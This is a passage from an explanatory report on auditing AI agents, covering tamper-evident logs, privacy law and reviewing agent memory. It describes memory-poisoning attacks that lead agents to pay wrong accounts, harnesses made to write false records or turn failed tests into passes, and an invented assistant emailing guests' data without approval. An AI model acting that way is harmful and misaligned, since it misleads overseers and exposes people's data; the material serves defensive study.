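Plain logging detected nothing, and no configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain missed changes to the last event for the same reason that someone with only the log can't detect the loss of record 3. The Merkle tree caught them because the test didn't change the tree's stored hashes. An intruder with full control of the machine could rebuild the tree, so the protection depends on a copy kept elsewhere. Only anchoring exposed this kind of rebuilding, which is covered in the last row of the table.

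Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes with the full system, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds a tree and signs a ledger transaction at the end of each batch. These delays are small compared with the duration of most tool calls. In a replay of 38 events from real coding agents, the full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging.

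The separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, but only one was relevant. Searching the recorder's fields returned only that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the scenario and the queries, so real investigators might see a smaller difference.

The system's goals explicitly exclude completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log will not contain it, and every check will still pass.

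### If the agent, harness or operator can't be trusted

Each protection assumes that certain parties can be trusted. Shah and Kathrotia, for instance, assume that an attacker can control what the agent reads but cannot tamper with the harness or the log store. They leave a compromised harness and a dishonest operator out of scope. Even under these assumptions, an attacker could steer the agent onto a channel that the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with events.

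| Assumption | What can happen if it fails | What an auditor can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't write to the log store | The agent edits, deletes or invents records | Copies and checkpoints stored elsewhere before the agent gained access |
| The harness is honest and works correctly | It omits actions or records false ones, and the chain verifies | Records from the called services, the network and the operating system |
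| The operator is honest | It rebuilds the chain, withholds part of it or turns recording off | Checkpoints from an outside witness, and other organisations' records obtained directly from them |

The harness is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it writes the records that everything else protects. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it had preserved exactly what the harness wrote.

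A harness can also produce a misleading record even when no one intends it to. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 unmodified SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, though the saved records looked orderly and complete. Investigators also found falsified tool-call records in the Hugging Face incident.

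Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. In another test, the researchers made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, scored by the majority answer of three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

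Dai and colleagues also used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It judged that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company also found none, though it gave one framework partial credit.

### Comparing records from separate systems

Zhao gives an example of what a second source adds. A company's signed, hash-chained agent log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't yet tell which, but now knows there is a discrepancy to explain.

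An auditor has to check the gateway's records against the agent log to find missing calls, and the agent log against the gateway's records to find invented ones.

Zhao also proves that signing the log cannot replace this comparison. Suppose the company claims that Maria approved every payment above €2,000. If the assistant also made an unapproved payment that the harness never recorded, the log, its signatures and its checkpoints would be identical to those in a history where the claim is true, so no rule based only on them can distinguish the two cases. The auditor can confirm the claim only with independent records that would have revealed any unapproved payment, but can refute it by finding one payment without an approval, provided the record of approvals is complete.

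Dai and colleagues built a general way to collect records independent of the harness. They routed all traffic between the harness and the model through a separate program that logged every message, and they also logged every process started and file changed on the machine. An automated check then compared these logs with the harness's own record.

The check exposed all 28 false records that aider's hash chain had accepted. In a stricter test, the researchers set the rules before creating the records and ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The check found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped calls.

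In one experiment, message traffic alone would not have revealed a falsified test result. The harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the record and the traffic contained the same false result. The operating-system log still contained the test's failing exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

An operator could also falsify the outside ledger. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger. An auditor who suspects the operator should also get records directly from the provider, because a copy supplied by the operator is much weaker evidence.

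These results come from five harnesses and coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work in a session lasting several days. The check can also miss a change to a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. Operating-system logs also have gaps. In tests of Nitro, other loggers lost 31% to 98% of their records under heavy load, so an event missing from such a log may still have happened.

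Numbering can make some of these gaps visible. In *HANSARD* (2026), recorders outside the agent number every message on each channel they watch. If number 57 follows number 55, message 56 is missing. An action on a channel without a recorder leaves no gap in the numbering.

The service that receives a call can also give the agent's owner a record directly. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. If the bank took part, the events team could check Tom's payment without relying on the assistant or the company that runs it. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in a laptop test that excluded network time.

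Figuera lists several limits. A service could collude with the operator, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. A public log could also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. The biggest obstacle is adoption. Services have little reason to issue receipts and, according to Figuera, none did in 2026.

### Is a public ledger worth it?

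Anchoring on a blockchain is the most disputed of these protections. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for using it in disputes between organisations. Suppose one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, and the result causes damage. If the companies never agreed on a witness, each may distrust the other's choice. With a public ledger, either can show when a batch of records existed, even if the company that wrote them has gone out of business.

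The same researchers consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For two organisations that already share a trusted auditor, they suggest that a public log or a timestamp-signing service may be cheaper and easier. They did not test either alternative, so their experiments show that some outside anchor is needed but not that it has to be a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes blockchain anchoring, but accepts that timestamp services and public logs may offer similar properties if the parties trust whoever runs them. Figuera chose a public log with several independent witnesses for Sello.

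A user in the Hacker News discussion went further and argued that if the operator sends its records to the customer promptly, the customer already has a copy and needs no third party. This works well for a customer who can store the records and mainly wants to catch later changes. If the operator also signs the records, the customer can show the copy to others. Sending copies works less well when the records are too sensitive to share in full, or when a third party needs to know that neither side has held anything back.

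The cost of anchoring depends heavily on the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. Larger batches cost less but leave a longer stretch of recent events unprotected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events exposed, and a batch of 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes.

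Even with a public ledger, the other company has to know in advance which ledger account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise the operator could anchor two versions from two accounts and later present whichever suits it. Somebody also has to keep the records, since the ledger holds only hashes. If the records are lost, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what was in it. But keeping the full text outside the chain makes it possible to erase personal data later without breaking the hashes.

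## Privacy, retention and legal duties

A guest tells the events team that she needs a halal meal. She has never used the assistant, but her name and a request that strongly suggests her religion may now be in the guest list, a transcript, a memory note and the audit log. These records also contain the florist's emails, Maria's private spending limit and perhaps the password to the team's mailbox. An auditor would like to keep everything unchanged because nobody knows which details will matter later, but many of the people named in the records would prefer to have it deleted.

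*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* prioritizes the needs of auditors. Its ledger is designed to expose any change, which makes it difficult to delete a person's data. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem in their survey of agent traces.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects anyone who can be identified from the data, whether or not they used the agent. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the events team's employer. An outside company that runs the assistant on the employer's instructions is normally a processor, with fewer duties.

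Article 5 of the GDPR requires an employer to collect personal data for a stated purpose, hold no more than that purpose needs, and delete the data or make it anonymous when the purpose ends. If the employer keeps tool-call logs to investigate wrong payments, it can't simply reuse them to measure how hard an employee works.

The guest can also ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. If the data didn't come from her, the employer must tell her whatever it knows about the source. Lineage records help with this, because a memory store that keeps only text doesn't show where the text came from. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the employer may have to remove Priya's remarks from the transcript.

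Article 17 lets people have their data erased in several situations, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the law requires the organisation to keep and data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. The record of a disputed payment would probably fall under the second exception, but a two-month-old chat about menus probably wouldn't. If an employer kept every transcript in case of a future lawsuit, the right to erasure would have little effect.

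### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. It also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

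Article 12 requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk agents, the article doesn't mention prompts, memory entries or approvals. A log could therefore comply with the article without containing enough information to explain Tom's payment. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical, non-binding guidance on record-keeping until European standards are ready.

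These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III of the Act | An agent that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| A product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws in Annex I that needs outside assessment | An agent that forms part of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

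A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For an agent whose model, tools and memory software change every few months, the exemption may depend on what counts as a significant change.

Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm. Booking venues and paying deposits isn't among the listed uses, so the events assistant is not high-risk as the team uses it. That could change if Maria had it rank applicants for waiting jobs. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on such cases, and two law firms' summaries contain points that matter for agents:

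- If several agents feed a system that makes decisions, the whole arrangement counts as one system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that only collects applicants' records would be part of the system that ranks them.
- A general-purpose system can be high-risk if its instructions and marketing don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Having a person check the output isn't enough to avoid this.

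The guidelines don't bind anyone, and the Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, provided the provider documents its assessment.

The AI Act therefore gives an operator a reason to refuse erasure only if its agent is high-risk and the duties have started to apply. Even then, the six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The Omnibus restates that, apart from two narrow provisions, the Act doesn't affect the GDPR. The events team's employer has to justify its logs under the GDPR alone.

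### Checking the Agent Audit Trail draft against the Act

Sharif presents the *Agent Audit Trail* format as a way to comply with Article 12, but the draft misstates the article in several places. Anyone who plans to rely on the format for compliance should read Article 12 first.

| The draft's account | The Act |
|---|---|
| Logging becomes mandatory in August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
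| Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards | Article 12(2) lists three purposes and mentions no standard |
| Article 12 sets the six-month minimum | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| The four detailed fields are in Article 12(1) | They are in Article 12(3) and apply only to remote biometric identification |
| Article 12(4) covers credit institutions | Article 12 has three paragraphs, and the rules for financial institutions are in Articles 19 and 26 |

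The first error was avoidable, since the draft is dated 19 August 2026, about three weeks after the Omnibus took effect. The other errors could lead a company to collect more than it needs. The draft recommends keeping records of high-risk systems for 12 months and records of other systems for six months. The AI Act requires neither period, so a company that adopts them still needs its own reason for keeping personal data that long.

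The draft also advises recording human operators by pseudonym or role. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verified a match, so a pseudonym would work only if a separate list linked it to a name.

### Redaction and separate storage

The simplest protection is redaction at capture, which removes sensitive text before the harness writes the record. It works well for passwords and access keys because an auditor needs only an identifier showing which credential the agent used.

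Redaction is harder when the sensitive detail is also the evidence. If the harness had masked every account number completely, nobody could have traced Tom's payment to note 212. Replacing each number with a consistent label, such as "account A", would still let investigators match the note to the payment. Automatic redaction also misses details that are sensitive only in combination, like the booking code and clinic directory in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*. Investigators cannot recover details that the harness has discarded.

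A second option is to keep only hashes in the log, as Sharif's format does, and put the full text in a separate store with stricter access. Each record's ID links the two. The organisation can then delete a text without changing the log.

### Why a hash can still identify someone

Hashing doesn't protect logged data from someone who can guess it. Sharif is right that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, but someone can hash each guess and look for a match. Suppose the log contains a hash of "Guest: [name]; meal: [diet]", and an employee has the list of 120 guests. With ten possible diets, there are only 1,200 combinations, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. A phone number with nine unknown digits has a billion possibilities, and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds.

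Long, unpredictable texts are much harder to guess from their hashes, but tool-call arguments are often short and follow a fixed format. The draft recommends a standard way of writing out content before hashing it, so that two parties hashing the same content always get the same result. This helps an honest auditor, but it equally helps anyone trying to guess the content from its hash.

The usual remedy is to add a long random value *s* to the content *x* before hashing:

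*h* = *H*(*x*, *s*).

The harness stores the random value *s* with the full text, outside the log. To honour an erasure request, the organisation deletes both *x* and *s*. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can test guesses against it without *s*. Using a different random value for each record also hides whether two records contain the same account number, which an auditor might want to know. Using one secret value for all records would keep these matches visible, but anyone who obtained the secret could test guesses against the whole log.

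### Erasing one record from a hash chain

Sharif erases a record without breaking the chain by replacing its content with a tombstone that keeps the ID, time and links. Because the new content has a different hash, the tombstone also stores the original hash. Verification software can compare that hash with the one in the next record and accept the change.

The draft recommends that the tombstone keep a fingerprint of the full content, to prove later that the content existed. That fingerprint includes no random value, so someone could still work out a short text by guessing. The draft states that a tombstone removes all personal data, but it also tells organisations to look for personal data "even in hashed form". It is safer to treat the fingerprint as personal data.

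Tombstones also create an integrity problem, because the next record's hash covers the original record and doesn't protect the tombstone's contents. Somebody could change the stated reason or date of the deletion, and the chain would still verify. An operator could also replace the record of an embarrassing payment with a tombstone and claim that a privacy request required it. To make this harder, the harness should add each erasure as a new record at the end of the chain, naming the request and the person who approved it. An outside witness that stores checkpoints would then detect any later change to that record.

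### One key per person

Organisations can avoid tombstones by encrypting each person's data with a separate key. The log stores the encrypted text and calculates its hashes from that, so destroying the guest's key makes her data unreadable without changing any records. This method also works on backups and on storage that doesn't allow deletion, where erasing data is otherwise hardest.

Encrypting each person's data with their own key, then destroying the key to erase the data, works better for databases with one person per row than for transcripts. If Priya writes, "The florist says Tom never paid her," the sentence concerns Priya, the florist and Tom. If reading it requires all three keys, destroying the florist's key also destroys evidence that Tom may need. If any one key is enough, the sentence stays readable after hers is destroyed. The harness must also identify everyone each passage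 concerns, including people who have no key yet because they have no account.

Destroying a key doesn't affect copies made before encryption. The memory store, its search index, any summaries and any copy of the key in an old backup need their own deletion process. Ding and colleagues say an agent has to keep track of a deletion request that has only partly spread through a system. The harness should therefore keep the request open until every store confirms the deletion.

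The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasing the text depends largely on whether anybody could still recover it. An organisation that keeps a spare key has limited who can read the text but hasn't erased it.

### Who may read the log

Most audits don't require the full text. An engineer looking for failed payments needs the tool, time and outcome. An auditor checking Maria's limit also needs the amounts and approvals. Only somebody investigating a particular incident needs to read what people wrote. An organisation can limit each person's access to what they need.

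| Level | What the reader sees | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Event data | Tool, time, outcome and record IDs | Engineers, as a matter of routine |
| Redacted records | Arguments and approvals, with names replaced by labels | Auditors, for a stated review |
| Full text | Relevant messages, results and memory entries | Named investigators, for one incident and a limited time |

The first level can reveal a good deal about a person without any message text. For example, a record might show that the assistant emailed an employment lawyer at 23:10 on Priya's behalf.

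The system should also record every time someone reads the logs, including who searched, for what, why, and which records they received. This access log is the main protection against a curious administrator, because permissions alone wouldn't stop them. Someone other than the administrator should review it, and it needs its own expiry date, since a search for "Priya sick leave" is itself personal data. The same rules should apply to software that reads logs. If an analysis agent has persistent memory, a detail from one investigation could surface in another.

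Outside bodies may also have a right to see the records. Under the amended AI Act, national authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act. They can request only documents that exist because of the Act and that they need for their work. The market surveillance authority can then request these from the provider or deployer.

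### When a memory entry outlives its transcript

Organisations often set a separate retention period for each kind of record. Transcripts might last 30 days, while memory entries stay until somebody deletes them. Each rule can be sensible by itself, but once a transcript expires, auditors can no longer use it to trace where a memory entry came from.

Ding and colleagues list five properties that a system with persistent state should preserve, including that deletions spread to derived entries and that the record of an entry's origin survives. A rule that deletes transcripts after 30 days easily violates the requirement to preserve origin records, because it removes the source while the agent continues to use what it learned.

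To see the effect, suppose Tom's payment had happened later than it did.

- Day 1: Priya's session reads the venue's website and stores note 212, with the wrong account number.
- Day 30: the system deletes the transcript of Priya's session.
- Day 90: Tom asks the assistant to pay the deposit, and it sends the money to the wrong account.

The payment record correctly lists note 212 as its source. How much more the auditor can learn depends on what the organisation kept after day 30.

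| What remains from day 1 | What the auditor can establish on day 90 |
|---|---|
| The note alone | The assistant had stored the wrong number |
| The note and its write record | The number came from a web page in Priya's session, and nobody with authority had approved it |
| The same, plus the passage the note came from | The page itself contained the wrong number, so the assistant didn't misread it |
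| The full transcript | Whether Priya saw the number, and what else the session read or stored |

Deleting Priya's transcript protected her privacy but also removed the evidence that she didn't enter the number herself, which she can't show with only the note.

The write record and the source passage would answer most of the auditor's questions, and they contain far less personal data than the transcript. The organisation should keep them at least as long as the entry can affect anything, and then for as long as somebody could reasonably dispute an action based on it. If the entry is deleted on day *D*, the last action that relied on it took place on day *A*, and disputes can arise for *P* days, the lineage should last until day

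*T* = max(*D*, *A* + *P*).

If the team deletes note 212 on day 95 and payments remain open to dispute for 180 days, *T* is max(95, 90 + 180), or day 270. Each new payment based on the note would extend this period, whereas a fixed period that starts when the session ends would stay the same. Even with Sharif's 12 months, an entry the agent recalled in month 13 would have no recorded origin.

Organisations that don't want to keep lineage that long can delete the entry together with its transcript, though the agent will then remember less. Alternatively, they can lower the entry's authority label when its lineage expires, so that the agent can still mention the account number but can't rely on it to make a payment.

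A lawsuit, or the expectation of one, can override the deletion schedule. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for expected litigation, if the information is lost and can't be replaced. If the events team worked in the US and expected to sue over the payment, it would have to suspend automatic deletion for the relevant records. The harness therefore needs a way to put individual sessions and memory entries on hold without stopping deletion for everything else.

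### What the model provider keeps

The model provider may also hold a copy of the prompts and answers. How long it keeps them can depend on the product, the customer's contract and exceptions such as misuse investigations. These terms change, so the organisation should save the version in force with its audit records. Otherwise, a later auditor may not be able to tell whether the provider ever held a copy.

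Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers after processing them, subject to any contractual exceptions. This leaves fewer places where the guest's data can leak, but it also removes the provider's copies, which Dai and colleagues used as an independent check. A customer who chooses such a contract should have someone other than the harness's operator keep a second record of the most consequential calls.

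The name can also lead people to overestimate how much data disappears. The contract covers the model provider, but the harness, the gateway, outside tools and the memory store can all keep the same text. A hosted agent that resumes work from a saved session has to store that session.

### Shared workspaces

When six colleagues share an assistant, none of them can consent for the others, or for the guests or the florist. Consent is also a weak legal basis for an employer, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and an employee may not feel able to refuse. Employers usually need another basis, such as a legitimate interest in investigating wrong payments, which they must weigh against the interests of the people in the records. Article 26 of the AI Act separately requires employers to inform workers about high-risk systems, but informing them doesn't replace the need for a legal basis.

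An administrator can often open every session, including Maria's private chat about the florist, but having access isn't a reason to read it. Someone investigating Tom's payment needs Tom's session, Priya's session and the history of note 212, but not the rest of what the team wrote that month. A sensible policy would require the administrator to name the incident, get a second person's approval before reading the full text, and tell the people concerned unless this would harm the investigation. National employment law may add conditions, such as consulting a works council.

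For routine supervision, summary statistics can replace most reading of conversations. The harness could report each week how many payments the assistant made, how many it was refused, and how many relied on a memory entry that came from a website. If one payment out of forty relied on such an entry, the statistics wouldn't explain it, but an auditor could open that payment's record and trace its lineage.

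Counts can still expose people in a team of six. If a report shows three requests about medical leave in a week when only Priya used the assistant, readers can tell that she made them. Hiding any figure based on fewer than five people helps, but a reader can sometimes work out a hidden figure by subtraction. If one report covers all six colleagues and another covers everyone except Priya, subtracting the second from the first gives Priya's figure. The organisation should therefore decide in advance which reports it will produce, and not let managers request a new breakdown whenever they are curious about somebody.

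## Reviewing what the memory contains and repairing it

In this invented case, the events assistant holds 1,000 memory entries by week nine, and nobody has read most of them. Entry 640 reads "Venues get the full guest list once a booking is confirmed (approved)". Priya had only suggested this and Maria never approved it, but the assistant has since emailed the list, including guests' meal requirements, to three venues. The numbers only illustrate how a review works.

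A review that could find and fix this entry has eight steps.

1. List every store that can feed the model's context.
2. Take a dated snapshot of each store.
3. Compare it with the last snapshot.
4. Rank the entries by what they could cause.
5. Trace the riskiest ones back to their sources, and forward to the entries and actions that relied on them.
6. Test whether they change what the agent does.
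7. Repair the memory, and whatever can be repaired outside it.
8. Check the repair.

The snapshot has to come before the repair, because the repair overwrites evidence.

### Copying and comparing the stores

The list should include undeclared stores, such as comments on the budget sheet, which the marked-entry test can help find. What belongs in a snapshot depends on the memory software. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied several kinds of memory in *MemSecBench*, a benchmark that follows harmful entries from storage to repair. For a memory system that keeps text files, they saved the files and rebuilt the search index from them. For Mem0, they saved the database and its change history.

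The comparison should cover each entry's links and description as well as its text. A-MEM, another memory system in the benchmark, links related notes. When it stores a new note, it calls a model that may also change the links and descriptions of neighbouring notes, so one addition can affect how the agent finds older entries.

The events team's week-four snapshot contained 720 entries. The assistant has since added 310, removed 30 and reworded 45 of the older ones. The auditor can therefore start with the 355 new or changed entries instead of all 1,000.

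Old entries can still be dangerous. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested planted entries that took effect only in session 100. Without defences in the memory system, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% on GPT-5-mini. The first review should therefore cover the whole store, and later reviews should recheck old entries that could authorise an action.

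### Ranking entries by what they can cause

The auditor sorts the 355 entries by the most serious thing each could lead the assistant to do.

| What the entry could do | Entries | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Permit an action | 9 | Read all |
| Supply the steps of a task | 16 | Read all |
| Determine where money, data or messages go | 30 | Read all |
| Anything else | 300 | Read a random sample of 60 |

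The assistant had filed entry 640 as a preference, so an auditor who relied on the stored type would have put it in the last group. An auditor can also use the recall log to rank entries, putting first those that were in the prompt before a payment or an outgoing email.

The random sample tests the ranking. Even if all 60 sampled entries are harmless, the group of 300 could still plausibly contain about 13 harmful ones.

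### Recognising a bad entry

| Problem | Warning sign | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False | It conflicts with another entry or a document | The most authoritative source, such as a signed contract |
| Outdated | It has no end date, or its source has changed | The current source, including any condition the entry left out |
| Out of scope | The agent recalled it for other people or another task | Who was present, and for what purpose, when the agent recorded it |
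| Sensitive | It mentions health, religion, passwords or private limits | Whether a current task needs it, and who can retrieve it |
| Planted | It gives an instruction or claims an approval that came from a page, file or message | The write record, and whether that source could authorise the action |

An entry can have several of these problems at once. In an example by Chen and colleagues, an attacker puts a payment instruction in a supplier's PDF and marks it as valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and on 13 July it sends money to an obsolete account. The stored entry looks like any other supplier preference, so the auditor has to open the PDF to see what is missing.

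An entry can also become outdated because of its sources. In Liu's audience-based design, an entry stops being current if any of its direct or indirect sources has been replaced, revoked or quarantined.

Scanning entries for suspicious wording works poorly. PurgeBench, built by the *memorywire* developers, plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store and scores attempts to clean it from 0 to 1. Doing nothing scores 0, as does wiping the store. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 because they look for injected commands and leaked secrets, whereas the planted entries were plausible false claims. The most effective method used each entry's recorded source, though the developers were testing their own format.

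### How often planted entries persist and cause harm

Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 configurations, which combined two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. In each case, the agent first encounters harmful content during an ordinary task. It later receives a harmless request that does not mention the planted content. In a separate test, the agent starts from the same poisoned memory and receives a general instruction to check its memory against trusted files and repair it.

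| Stage | Average rate |
|---|---|
| The memory accepts a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| The harmful content is in memory afterwards | 84.2% of all cases |
| The agent recalls it in the later task | 76.1% of all cases |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% of all cases |
| The whole sequence ends in the harmful action | 50.3% of all cases |
| The agent removes or neutralises the content | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
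| The agent keeps every required harmless entry | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
| The agent does both | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

Attacks fail most often between recall and adoption, so many harmful entries in a recall log will not have affected what the agent did.

These figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The cases assume that harmful content has already reached the agent, and the later task gives the agent a natural reason to recall it. In the case the paper describes most fully, the user tells the agent to save the harmful exception. In more than two-fifths of the cases, the content arrives through user messages rather than files, tools or websites.

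Each configuration ran each case once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models under test, also judged most of the results. Its judgments matched those of each of two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 records.

The repair results suggest that asking an agent to clean its own memory unsupervised is risky. In about 30% of poisoned cases, the agent removed the harmful content but lost something it should have kept. Success also varied widely between harnesses. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases in OpenClaw and 24.0% in Hermes. An organisation therefore has to test the combination of model, memory system and harness it uses.

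### Tracing entry 640

The write record shows that a consolidation run created entry 640 in week six. One of the entry's sources was note 388, "Priya suggested sending venues the guest list early". That note came from a week-five message in which Priya asked, "Could we send the venue the list early so they can plan the seating?" Nobody replied. The merge replaced "suggested" with "approved", an example of the authority loss that consolidation can cause.

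The auditor then follows the links forward. The assistant derived 14 entries from entry 640, directly or through intermediate entries. The tool-call log lists three emails that the assistant sent with entry 640 or one of those 14 in its prompt.

If the memory has no lineage, the auditor has to reconstruct these steps from session logs and source code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool to help analysts find where an attack entered an agent application. In case studies of eight attacks on five applications, an analyst using Origin identified every entry point. Those cases all began with an attack, whereas entry 640 began with a colleague's harmless question.

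### MemLineage

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records a memory entry's ancestry when the agent writes it and checks that ancestry before sensitive actions. Each writer, such as a user, an agent or a tool, has its own signing key. The signature covers the text, the writer, the trust level and the links to earlier entries, so nobody can change the trust level without invalidating the signature. The system also adds each entry to a Merkle log, which marks deletions with a tombstone and keeps the original record.

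A signature identifies the writer but doesn't show where the writer got the information. If the assistant summarises a fraudulent web page, it signs the summary with its own valid key. MemLineage therefore links each new entry *c* to the entries *p* that were in the model's context when it wrote *c*. Each link has a weight *w* from 0 to 1, which estimates how strongly *p* influenced *c*. The new entry's trust level is

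*T*(*c*) = max *T*(*p*), over all *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*.

Higher values of *T* mean less trust, from 0 for a trusted source to 3 for outside content. An entry takes the highest *T* among the sources whose influence on it passes the threshold *τ*. The simplest weighting gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1. Another uses a second model to estimate the influence, which adds a model call to each write.

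Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the trust labels that the harness has attached to entries in the prompt. It can allow the action, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entries and let the agent try again. It can also replace a single value. For example, a rule might allow the recipient's account number to come from a trusted bill but not from a web page. If the agent proposes a number from a web page, the gate substitutes the one on the bill and records both sources.

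| Test | Without MemLineage | With MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| Three scripted attacks | All 3 succeed, or 2 with signatures alone | None succeeds |
| Two-session attack, GPT-5.3-Codex | Harmful action in 25% of 20 runs | 0% |
| Two-session attack, GPT-5.4-mini | Harmful action in 20% of 10 runs | 0% |
| Six banking tasks, with an agent set up to trust tool output | 6 attacks succeed | None succeeds |

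The scripted attacks show that the mechanism works as designed, but the live samples are small. With none in 20 runs, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 16%. In the banking tasks, refusing the attacker's payment let the agent complete only two of the six user requests. Replacing the untrusted values with trusted ones raised this to four, but the researchers supplied the trusted values. A real system would have to get them from its own bank connection or contact list.

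The rule has a serious weakness in that MemLineage trusts any entry with no link above the threshold. An entry can lack such a link because the harness failed to record a source, or because influence appears to fade over several rewrites. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous weight. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the warning disappears at that step. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source, but it also blocks legitimate instructions that users saved directly.

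MemLineage also assumes that the host machine, the keys and the model are uncompromised, and that the original trust labels are correct. It treats user messages as trusted, so entry 640 could pass the ancestry check. To stop the emails, the team would need a separate rule that only Maria can authorise sharing the guest list.

### Testing whether an entry changed a decision

The recall log shows that entry 640 or one of its descendants was in the prompt before each email, but the assistant might have sent the list anyway. A counterfactual test checks this by rerunning the decision with and without the suspected entries. The auditor keeps the model version, request, tools and other entries the same, and uses a test mailbox so that no email reaches a venue.

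The same model can respond differently to identical prompts, so both versions need repeated runs. If the assistant sends the list in *a* of *n* runs with the entries and *b* of *n* runs without them, the estimated effect is

*a*/*n* − *b*/*n*.

Here are invented results for the three emails, with 20 runs of each version.

| Email | List sent with the entries | List sent without them | Difference |
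|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside Hall | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 55 points |
| Second venue | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 70 points |
| Third venue | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 points |

For Riverside Hall, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30 to 80 points, so the entries probably influenced that decision. The third email would probably have gone out anyway, because Tom had asked the assistant to send the list. It still disclosed guests' meal requirements, so it needs attention too.

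A single pair of runs could easily have misled the auditor. If an entry has no effect and the assistant sends the list 30% of the time, the chance that it sends the list only in the run with the entry is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. A single pair can also miss a real effect. If the true rates were 70% with the entry and 15% without it, as the Riverside Hall results suggest, one pair would fail to show the expected difference about 40% of the time.

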